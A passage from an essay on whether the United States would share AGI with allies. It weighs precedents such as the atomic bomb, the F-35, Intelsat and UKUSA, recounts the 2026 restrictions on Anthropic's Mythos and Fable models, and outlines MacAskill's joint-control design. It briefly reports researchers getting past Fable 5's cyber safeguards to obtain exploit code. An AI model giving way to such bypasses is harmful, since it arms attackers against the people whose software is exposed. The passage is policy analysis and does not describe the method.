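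The 1958 agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from the part that covers transfers of material and equipment (IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024)). Malcolm Chalmers, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, welcomed the change because a future American government could no longer use renewal as leverage (RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024)). The United States still has other leverage, because Britain's warheads are carried by American-built Trident missiles.

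### The F-35: work and aircraft, but not the code

The United States developed the F-35 fighter, Belfield's preferred model, partly with allies' money. Eight countries joined the development phase, and their rights depended on which of three contribution tiers they were in. Britain, alone in the top tier, paid about $2 billion. In the middle tier, Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark, in the bottom tier, each paid between $100 million and $200 million.

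In the F-35 programme, partners in a higher tier had more staff in the programme office and more influence over the design. Britain, which had joined at the concept stage, had a real say in the version that can land vertically on a small carrier. Every partner's companies could bid for work, but the programme did not guarantee them a share in proportion to their government's payment. British firms did very well under this arrangement and make about 15% of every F-35 by value, including those sold to other countries, although Britain has planned to buy only 138 of more than 3,000.

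Belfield puts the initial cost of the F-35's research and development at $400 billion and compares it to the cost of a very large computing cluster, but that figure appears to include the cost of buying the aircraft. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put development at about $55 billion and the whole acquisition, including about 2,450 aircraft for the American forces, at just under $400 billion. The allies paid between $4 billion and $5 billion towards development, less than a tenth of its cost. The programme is therefore a good precedent for selling allies a place in an American project, but it gives little reason to expect them to pay for much of it. They contributed more by buying aircraft, which spread the fixed costs over a longer production run.

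Allies argued with the United States mostly about the F-35's software. The aircraft relies on millions of lines of code to fly, find targets and recognise enemy radars, and a country without the source code cannot change these functions itself. In March 2006 Britain's procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain might not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate and upgrade it independently. President Bush and Tony Blair announced in May that Britain would have "operational sovereignty", and Britain signed up for the production phase that December. In 2009 an American programme official said that no partner would receive the source code. The United States would make the upgrades, and partners would prepare their own data on threats at a laboratory in Florida.

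Britain, in the top tier of partners, could use and adjust the F-35 but could not rewrite its software. An ally that could send requests to an AGI and adapt it to local needs, while the weights stayed on American computers, would be in a similar but more exposed position. Britain keeps its F-35s on its own bases and could fly them for a while even if the United States stopped sending parts and updates.

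Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme showed that these rights were conditional. Turkey had planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 parts, including sections of the fuselage. In July 2019 it took delivery of a Russian air defence system, the S-400. The United States expelled it from the programme within days, arguing that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey said it had already paid $1.4 billion. It took none of the aircraft home, and the US Air Force bought some of those built for it.

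The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million to replace Turkey's F-35 suppliers, and it kept buying their parts until others were ready. That figure is a rough measure of how much protection Turkey got from its contribution. The United States had a serious security reason for expelling Turkey, and other partners could avoid expulsion by not buying Russian missiles. But a partner's contribution will not protect its rights if the leader can replace that contribution for about 1% of the cost of development. Belfield's list of F-35 partners leaves out Turkey, whose experience may matter most to an ally considering joining his project.

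### Intelsat: a leader that gave up votes

Intelsat was founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar offer it as a model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), and MacAskill's 2026 design for an AGI project builds on it. Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the service. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies won contracts in proportion to investment only if their bids were competitive on price and quality.

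Members' votes depended on their expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules prevented new members from reducing its share below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of major decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so it also needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, which let the United States overrule Europe with the help of the other three. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

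The United States could have built the system alone. It had a large technical lead. Comsat, the company that represented it and managed the network, had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the agreements were signed. No foreign government had put much pressure on the United States to share. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that it chose to share because satellites were strategically important. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race, and a global satellite network was one of the answers. American officials wanted to impress developing countries, influence what their people watched and heard, and keep those countries from becoming communist. They expected the telephone company AT&T, left to itself, to serve mainly the profitable routes between rich countries.

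Intelsat refutes a simple version of the objection to sharing AGI, that governments never share anything of strategic value. But a communications network becomes more valuable as others join it, so Intelsat's strategic value was close to the opposite of positional value, which falls as others gain the same thing. If the United States had kept its satellites to itself, it could not have used them to communicate with other countries or impress them.

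The United States did not share the parts of space technology that it valued for war. Its armed forces set up their own classified satellites, and export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from them. The United States also kept control of rockets, which are closely related to nuclear missiles. In the 1970s it would launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if the owners did not use the satellite commercially. This condition helped persuade Europe to build the Ariane rocket.

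The most impressive part of Intelsat's history is that the United States accepted a limit on its voting power. To get a quick agreement on good terms, it had promised to renegotiate later. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the other members expected to be in a stronger position by then. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and removed Comsat from management over the following years.

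A leader therefore gave up control, as it had promised. But its power was declining, which favored its partners, whereas in the commitment problem the leader's power is growing. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this difference and write that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early influence if AGI makes it more dominant over time.

MacAskill and Hadshar concede other differences between AGI and satellites. AGI would have more important military uses, which might make the United States less willing to share it and could make sharing legally difficult. Governments have also been less involved in AI than they were in satellites. The possible benefits of AGI are much larger, which they think might help, since even a small share would be worth having. The United States also depends on allies for chips and chipmaking machines, whereas it hardly needed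 their technology for satellites. To deal with the military problem, they suggest limiting full membership to a few close allies, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners. They leave open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member that gained a decisive advantage.

### Signals intelligence: secrets shared for eighty years

The Five Eyes partnership is the strongest counterexample to the claim that states will not share what their armed forces value most. It grew out of wartime codebreaking. On 5 March 1946, British and American intelligence officials signed what became known as the UKUSA agreement, under which the two countries would intercept and decode foreign communications together. Canada, Australia and New Zealand became full members over the next ten years.

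Truman signed the McMahon Act less than five months after the UKUSA agreement, so the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets with Britain in the same year that it agreed to share intercepts. The usual explanations for the break over the bomb do not account well for this difference. Soviet spies were a danger to both arrangements. Both agreements were also secret, and the British and American governments did not publish the text of UKUSA until 2010.

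That text requires much more sharing of information than the Quebec Agreement did. The parties were to exchange everything they intercepted, decoded and translated, unless one asked for an exception and the other agreed. Even here the leader protected know-how more carefully than results, because either side could withhold a technique when its special interests required it, provided that it told the other.

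Signals intelligence has great military value and is easy to copy. It is also positional in one sense, because a decoded message becomes far less useful once the enemy learns that someone can read it. But Britain could read a Soviet message without making it any less useful to the United States. Similarly, the student in the earlier example loses her advantage if she sends the leaked exam paper to the whole class, but not if she shows it to a friend at another school. The effect of sharing depends on whether the recipient is a competitor and whether they can keep a secret.

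The United States also relies on its partners for signals intelligence every day, because some radio signals and undersea cables can be intercepted only from certain places. During the Cold War Britain listened from Cyprus and Hong Kong, and since 1970 Australia has hosted an American satellite ground station at Pine Gap. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the United States had paid GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, at least £100 million over three years. When a computer failure stopped much of the US National Security Agency's work for about three days in January 2000, GCHQ took over some of it.

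Intercepts also lose most of their intelligence value within a year, and a target can make the methods used to read them useless by changing its codes. A member that took everything its partners had and then left would soon have little of value. By contrast, the United States could leave its nuclear partnership with Britain in 1946 with most of what it needed to make bombs, because British scientists had already taught it what they knew.

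This means the partners lose something if they expel a member. In 1985 New Zealand refused to admit an American warship that might have been carrying nuclear weapons. The United States ended its military alliance with New Zealand in practice and reduced the flow of intelligence, but kept it in the signals partnership. In 1989 New Zealand opened a new listening station at Waihopai, which also benefited its partners.

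UKUSA has limits as a precedent. Members still mark some documents as closed to all foreigners, including the other members. Reading other countries' messages has never let one state dominate the rest, so a leader that shares this intelligence gives up much less than a decisive advantage. The partners also mostly share information, and each government can act on it as it likes.

### What the lasting partnerships had in common

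| | What partners put in | What the leader promised | What partners received | Did the leader still need them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | Early research, scientists, uranium | Consent before use, exchange of research, collaboration after the war | Consent once, little information after 1946, British access to designs from 1958 | For ore and bases, not for science |
| **F-35** | $4–5 billion for development, parts, orders for aircraft | A chance to bid for work, some influence, aircraft | Work and aircraft but no source code; Turkey lost its place | Yes as customers, but it could replace one supplier |
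| **Intelsat** | Capital, telephone traffic, ground stations | Service, profits, technical data, votes, later renegotiation | All of these, with more votes from 1973 | Yes, for every international call |
| **UKUSA** | Intercepts, codebreakers, listening sites | Nearly all intercepts and translations | Most of them | Yes, every day |

The table suggests that leaders kept sharing more because they still needed their partners than because of what those partners had already contributed. Britain had arguably earned more by 1945 than any F-35 partner has since, yet it received less. It had contributed mostly knowledge, which the Americans kept when the British went home. Partners that provide ground stations and listening posts keep them, so the leader continues to need those partners.

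Need does not explain everything, since Britain had uranium in 1947 and still lost its right to consent to the use of the atomic bomb. Senators objected to that right more than to any other part of the wartime bargain. It was also unusual, because none of the partnerships that lasted let allies forbid the leader to use its most powerful weapon. The British right of 1958 covered only forces in which Britain had a direct share. The United States can fly its own F-35s wherever it likes and act on British intercepts without asking. Intelsat's members could outvote the United States only on a civilian system, and American forces had their own satellites.

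Trained model weights resemble the bomb designs because a leader can keep using them after its partners leave. But while AI is improving quickly, a model is also a little like an intercept, since it may be out of date within a year and the next one will need new chips. Allies would be safer relying on the leader's need for new chips than on its gratitude for past contributions.

Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and people remember them partly because they were important or successful. Only the bomb shows how a leader acts when it alone has a weapon that might be decisive. The United States passed the McMahon Act and took back Britain's right of consent during its monopoly, which lasted until the Soviet test of August 1949.

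## Would the United States share AGI to protect its own security?

A leader that no longer needs its allies' money or uranium may still depend on their security for its own. In June 2017 Russian military hackers exploited poor security at a small Ukrainian software company to hide a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to its popular accounting package. The program spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, and the American drug company Merck lost the use of tens of thousands of computers. The White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

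This is a security spillover, an effect of one state's safety or weakness on another's safety. If AGI is good at finding and repairing such weaknesses, the United States would have a selfish reason to let allies use it, even if they paid nothing.

### Protection that allies get for nothing

In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, while Denmark spent 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%, although both were much closer to the Soviet army. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains the difference without assuming that Americans were more generous. If NATO deters a Soviet attack, it protects Luxembourg whether or not Luxembourg pays, and protecting Luxembourg as well as Germany and France costs almost nothing extra.

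Suppose a large country would buy ten units of defence if it were alone, and a small one would buy four. Once they are allies, the small country already benefits from the large one's ten units, so in the simplest version of the model it buys none. Among NATO's members, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, though the correlation was only moderate (0.49). Portugal, one of the smallest, was an exception, spending 7.7% of its income on defence while fighting an independence movement in Angola.

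Olson and Zeckhauser add that a state is always worse off when a country that shares its interests falls to an enemy, because the enemy becomes stronger. A large ally therefore can't easily threaten to abandon a small one that refuses to pay.

Spillovers give the United States a reason to share AGI, but they also weaken its allies' incentive to contribute. If the United States would protect Danish power stations for its own sake, Denmark has little reason to pay for the protection. Unlike with deterrence, the United States could cut off one ally's access to an AI model while leaving the rest connected. It could use that threat to demand payment, but carrying it out would leave a weak point in its own defences.

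### When the least protected ally sets the risk

How much an ally's weakness matters depends on how the allies' separate efforts combine. People usually assume that the efforts add up, as when several countries send troops to the same front. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, every member is only as well protected as the least protected one, while under a best-shot rule, the single best effort benefits everyone.

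Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was a low island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so nobody can rely on a neighbour's higher wall and neglect their own. Hirshleifer concluded that people come closer to providing enough of a shared good under the weakest-link rule than under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had volunteers play games with each rule and found the same pattern.

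An AGI project would involve both best-shot and weakest-link problems. Building the first AGI is close to a best-shot problem because one success is enough. Allies who expect to benefit anyway will be tempted to leave the expense to the United States. Defending connected networks is closer to a weakest-link problem.

Suppose the leader shares a military supply network with three allies, and an intruder who gets in anywhere can do damage worth 100 to the leader. The leader's own defences stop 95% of serious attacks. Those of allies A, B and C stop 90%, 80% and 50%. An attacker who knows this will go through C, so the leader's expected loss from an attack is

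L(1 − p)

where L is the damage and p is the share of attacks that the least protected member stops. This comes to 100 × 0.5, or 50. If the leader improves its own defences from 95% to 99%, it still expects to lose 50. If it instead lets C use an AI that finds and repairs flaws, and C's defences improve to 80%, the expected loss falls to 20. Any further help for C would be wasted unless B improved too.

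The leader could instead disconnect C. Brooks raises a similar option in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objecting that a resident of Hirshleifer's island could wall in his own land. If two people each own half of a square island, each has two sides' worth of coast to protect. An owner who distrusts his neighbour can stay dry by also building a wall along the boundary, which requires half as much wall again. Disconnecting C would cause the leader fairly little disruption if C were a minor supplier, but a great deal if C were Japan or Britain, whose armed forces and banks work with American ones every day.

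Most real networks are also less fragile than the one in the example, so an intruder in a Belgian hospital's network does not automatically reach the Pentagon's. The stronger spillover may come from shared software, since the hospital and the Pentagon probably run some of the same programs. If the hospital's supplier finds and fixes a flaw in a shared program, American users become safer too, though American spies can no longer exploit the flaw.

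### Each partner is another place to leak

The weakest-link rule also applies to secrets, where it is a reason not to share. A rival needs only one copy of a model's weights and will try to steal it from whoever guards it worst. If each government with a copy has a 3% chance of having it stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 26% with ten governments and 37% with fifteen.

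To add this risk to the example, suppose that the leader would lose 500 if there were a leak. The chance of a leak is 2% if C has supervised use on the leader's own computers and 10% if the leader hands C the weights. Suppose also that the leader would lose cooperation worth 25 if it disconnected C.

| What the leader does about C | Expected loss from an attack | Expected cost of a leak, or of disconnection | Total |
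|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Disconnects it | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Gives it supervised use | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Gives it the weights | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The figures are invented, but the gap between the last two rows does not depend much on them. C repairs its networks equally well either way, so giving it the weights adds risk without adding protection. The one exception is if an ally refuses to send its most secret code to American computers. The leader could then run the model on a guarded machine in the ally's country, at a risk somewhere between the two.

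Klaus Fuchs, the spy whom Belfield cites, is a historical warning about sharing secret work with allies. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain. He was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he came to the United States with the British mission in December 1943. American officials had accepted British assurances about the mission's members instead of investigating them. In 1945 Fuchs gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. His arrest in February 1950 helped end talks on renewing nuclear cooperation with Britain.

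But the Soviet Union would have learned a good deal about the bomb even if the United States had excluded the British. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave the Soviet Union an account of the same design, and David Greenglass, an American machinist there, passed on sketches of parts. Fuchs did add to the damage, because he knew more than either of them and because having several sources helped Soviet scientists check that the information was genuine.

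The allies responded by agreeing on stricter rules. American and British officials compared their vetting methods, and in 1952 Britain began to investigate the backgrounds of people in the most sensitive jobs. Before then, it had mostly checked names against security files. Agreements on sharing secrets now commonly require the recipient to guard them as strictly as the owner does and to get the owner's consent before passing them on.

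A model that stays on the leader's computers is easier to protect, because the leader can cut off a suspicious user at once. Nobody can memorise its weights the way Fuchs could memorise a bomb design. A user can still use the model's answers to train another one, so supervising users reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't remove it.

### How the United States cut off foreign users in 2026

In 2026 the United States faced a small version of this choice. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software, and they found more than 10,000 serious ones. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries if they met its security requirements. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure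 in 15+ Countries* relayed a list that included Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, as well as India and Switzerland, which are not treaty allies of the United States.

Anthropic's reasons largely concerned spillovers. It chose organisations such as power and water companies, and suppliers whose software many others rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards.

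The same day, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. Just Security noted that the order expressly did not create a compulsory licence.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it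 switched off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Allies objected at the G7 summit in France the following week. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), citing the New York Post, reports that British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An unnamed American official told the Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical".

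On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting its new model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Stack cited a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. OpenAI said that such limits should not become normal procedure, partly because they kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners".

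The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. These partners had to wait longest, even though the spillover argument gave them the strongest claim to access.

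### Was the ban good for American security?

The directive was a response to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, the government worried more broadly that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the official justification, which referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States".

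Anthropic replied that the researchers had found nothing special, because all the older and weaker models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and its reply doesn't cover every danger. By its own account, Mythos 5 without Fable's safeguards was better at exploiting flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. But if a Chinese model could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown, keeping Fable from British users would not have stopped China from doing it.

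The official who called exemptions illogical had a point, at least if the threat was a stolen or borrowed account. One exempt country with careless users would be enough to let a foreign spy in. But careless American users were a danger for the same reason. A ban based on nationality could not have dealt with them, just as a nationality check would not have stopped Hall and Greenglass.

Matthew Ferren, a former cyber strategist at the Defense Department, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the ban wasted time. He cited estimates that Chinese models were three to eight months behind American ones. Until they caught up, defenders could repair flaws that attackers could not yet find, so he wanted as many defenders as possible to have the best models, even if some attackers got them too. On those estimates, the ban's 18 days took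 up between 7% and 20% of the time available. Ferren also reported that unauthorised people had already reached models meant only for approved users, a reason for the ban that has more to do with partners.

Critics close to the president included David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who warned that such restrictions undercut Trump's own strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

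The episode is an imperfect test of the spillover argument for two reasons. First, the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hostility may have made the directive harsher, though it cannot easily explain the limits on OpenAI. Second, Anthropic rather than the government had originally decided to protect foreign power stations.

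Even so, the government seems to have treated allies' use of the model mainly as a possible leak. It lifted the controls after Anthropic had promised closer cooperation with American agencies and trained a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. None of the reasons the government gave in public was about the danger that poorly defended allies posed to the United States.

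### Access at the government's discretion

The controls ended, but in a letter seen by Thomas and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

In July, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the companies had chosen their own partners. CNBC also reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would give one government body the authority to approve partners (Quartz, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources described something closer to an order (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

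In early August the leading companies agreed to a framework for reviewing new models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not publish it, so outsiders could not see which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had said much the same of the June order.

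An ally under this system has supervised use of American models but no right to it. In June, for example, several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while shut out of the newest models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the European Union could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older OpenAI model, but was still negotiating for Mythos.

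Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress set up an agency to review models, with powers short of a complete shutdown, and that the United States and its allies eventually recognise each other's reviews. Rasser also points out that the legal basis for the June directive was uncertain. When a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it may not count as an export. A law that settled the question would give allies somewhat firmer access, though a later Congress could change it.

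### Help with defence, but not control

Spillovers give the United States a fairly good reason to share protection and supervised use, but much less reason to share weights and almost none to share control. If a Japanese water company uses an American model to fix the software in its pumps, Americans become slightly safer, but giving Japan a vote on what the United States trains next would not provide that benefit.

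*Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and lists ways to do the first while limiting the second. Besides monitoring access, the leader could offer models that are one to three generations old or built for a single purpose, or limit how many copies an ally runs at once. For cyber defence, age is the most troublesome of these limits, because an old model may miss flaws that an attacker's new one finds. A leader that wanted the full benefit of a safer ally would therefore have to share a model close to its best.

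Spillovers might justify more sharing if the main danger were AI that its developers could not control. Such a system could harm people everywhere, whoever built it, and everyone's risk would depend on the least careful developer. The leader would then want to give every other developer its best safety methods, its records of near misses and its tests for dangerous behaviour.

Refusing to share models might also increase the number of developers the United States had to worry about. RUSI warns that the June ban encouraged other countries to build their own models, and notes that a group of British companies had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The ban was only a few days old, so it is very unlikely to have caused the group to form, but it gave the group a better argument for funding.

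Joint safety work already goes further than most other sharing. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, and after the ban it ran its Zero Energy test on OpenAI's strongest models without their safeguards. An ally's government therefore had more freedom with those models than almost any American company. It had this freedom because the institute was good at finding problems that OpenAI and the United States also wanted to know about.

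Some safety research requires access to the weights, because researchers need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Allied scientists could do this work at a guarded American site without taking a copy of the weights home. Sharing control is harder to justify on safety grounds, but an ally with its own frontier project might earn a share. If Britain could build a dangerous system, the United States might accept a joint rule on when to halt training, since the rule would bind Britain too.

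An American government that feared losing control of AI would have at least as much reason to share safety methods with China as with an ally such as the Netherlands, because in late 2026 China was the only other country close to the frontier. The United States had similarly brought Russian engineers into the Space Station because of what they might otherwise do. The Netherlands could expect test results and warnings, but it would have little to offer in exchange for a veto because it had no frontier project to halt.

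## Would fear of misuse by one state lead governments to share control?

A Dutch veto would do little for American cyber defences, but it might stop an American president from using AGI to dominate other countries or Americans themselves. The danger of such misuse makes the main objection to sharing a reason for it. If AGI could let one government rule all the others, nobody outside that government should want it to hold AGI alone, and people should want joint control more as the stakes rise.

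MacAskill uses a version of this argument to support the design that Forethought published in January 2026. He reasons that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a project is safer if it answers to several of them rather than one. Suppose that each of nine leaders independently has a one in ten chance of wanting to abuse AGI. The risk of abuse is one in ten if one leader controls it alone, but about one in 15,600 if abuse requires the consent of six. Real leaders influence one another, so the true risk would be higher. If the country hosting the project can act without the others' consent, the risk is one in ten again.

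### Allies, rivals and Americans

America's allies have the clearest reason to want joint control. If the United States builds AGI alone, they will have no say in how it uses AGI. But the United States does not fear its own misuse of AGI, so allies would have to offer or threaten something to get a share of control. MacAskill suggests that, besides withholding chips, they could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or build their own AGI, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. He admits that such threats are far from today's politics, and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe that AGI is close.

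Katzke and Futerman describe how China or Russia might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, betting that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to calm its rivals' fear of the project. But sharing control with allies would not calm it much, since China would still face a project run by the United States and its closest partners.

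Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence at all. They argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, racing together 1, and being left behind 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, it should race whatever it expected its rival to do. So their conclusion depends on their view that even the winner of a race would do worse than under mutual restraint, because it would risk war, losing control of the AI, and dictatorship at home.

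That last danger gives Americans themselves a reason to share control. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to dominate other countries would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power inside the United States. Suppose that a political party values sole American control of AGI at 10 if it holds the presidency, −30 if its opponents do, and shared control at 0. It should prefer shared control unless it is more than 75% sure of holding the presidency when AGI arrives.

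Fear of misuse gives the leading state a better reason to give up some control than the other two fears do, but the people with the strongest motive to share it would not be running the project. A president who expected to keep power would lose by sharing it. Members of Congress, judges and the opposition would gain, and so might engineers who were reluctant to work on a government project without checks. They would probably try American checks first, such as a law requiring congressional approval for certain uses. Foreign partners would be harder to remove, since a president can dismiss an American inspector but not the German chancellor. But many Americans would be more alarmed by a German veto than by an unchecked president of their own party.

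### A monopoly on offer in 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A State Department report in March proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no great power able to veto it.

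The order of steps was a serious obstacle. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. According to an account published by the IAEA, it would have handed over its technical knowledge first, then its plants and nuclear materials, and its weapons laboratories and finished bombs last. The authority would have begun by surveying the world's uranium, which meant sending foreigners into the Soviet Union early. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States could have walked away halfway through with its bombs intact, having learned where Soviet uranium was.

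Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, they would consider how to make sure that everyone obeyed only after that. If Stalin had continued his bomb programme in secret, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. Baruch had said that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it", and the Soviet Union could say the same about giving up its secrecy.

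Better sequencing might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make it fail. Relations were already deteriorating, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and doubts that Stalin wanted an agreement. Ten members of the commission voted for the plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

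American officials' willingness to share control also depended on how long they expected their nuclear monopoly to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed wartime science, warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and they favoured international control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need one or two decades. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing belief among prominent officials that the United States could and should keep its monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

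The United States would be in much the same position just after it built AGI. Governments could agree on joint control more easily beforehand, when no state yet has a winning weapon to give up and the United States cannot be sure of building one first.

### MacAskill's design

MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", would set up joint control before AGI exists. He describes it as a work in progress and expects to be wrong about many of the details.

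The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They already share intelligence or supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan could join later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more willing to join. Members would contribute money, goods or services, and would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

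A country outside the project could remain "in good standing" by not training such models. In return, it would receive cheap but restricted use of the project's AI, some of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with countries not in good standing.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15%. MacAskill reserves 10% for countries in good standing and would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote. Most questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to support it. Such decisions include releasing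 a model or its weights and setting the goals that developers train into it.

The voting rules protect partners less than they appear to. Because the United States has 52%, nothing can pass without it. MacAskill's draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, so the United States could block any formal punishment of itself. The draft also leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree. Without it, if companies and individuals bought the whole 23% of non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could make even major decisions alone.

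MacAskill does not rely on votes alone, and includes technical safeguards against an American takeover.

| Feature | What it should prevent | How a determined United States might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds rule | Releasing a model or changing its goals over partners' objections | Use the model in secret without releasing it, or ignore the vote |
| Split, encrypted weights | Running the finished model alone | Copy the weights while the model is running with permission |
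| Kill switches | Seizing the data centres once AGI exists | Disable the switches first, or move the model to a hidden site |
| Half the computing abroad | Seizing all the chips at once | Manage with the American half while building more |
| Limit on outside training | Building a separate AGI | Train one in secret |

### Split weights and kill switches

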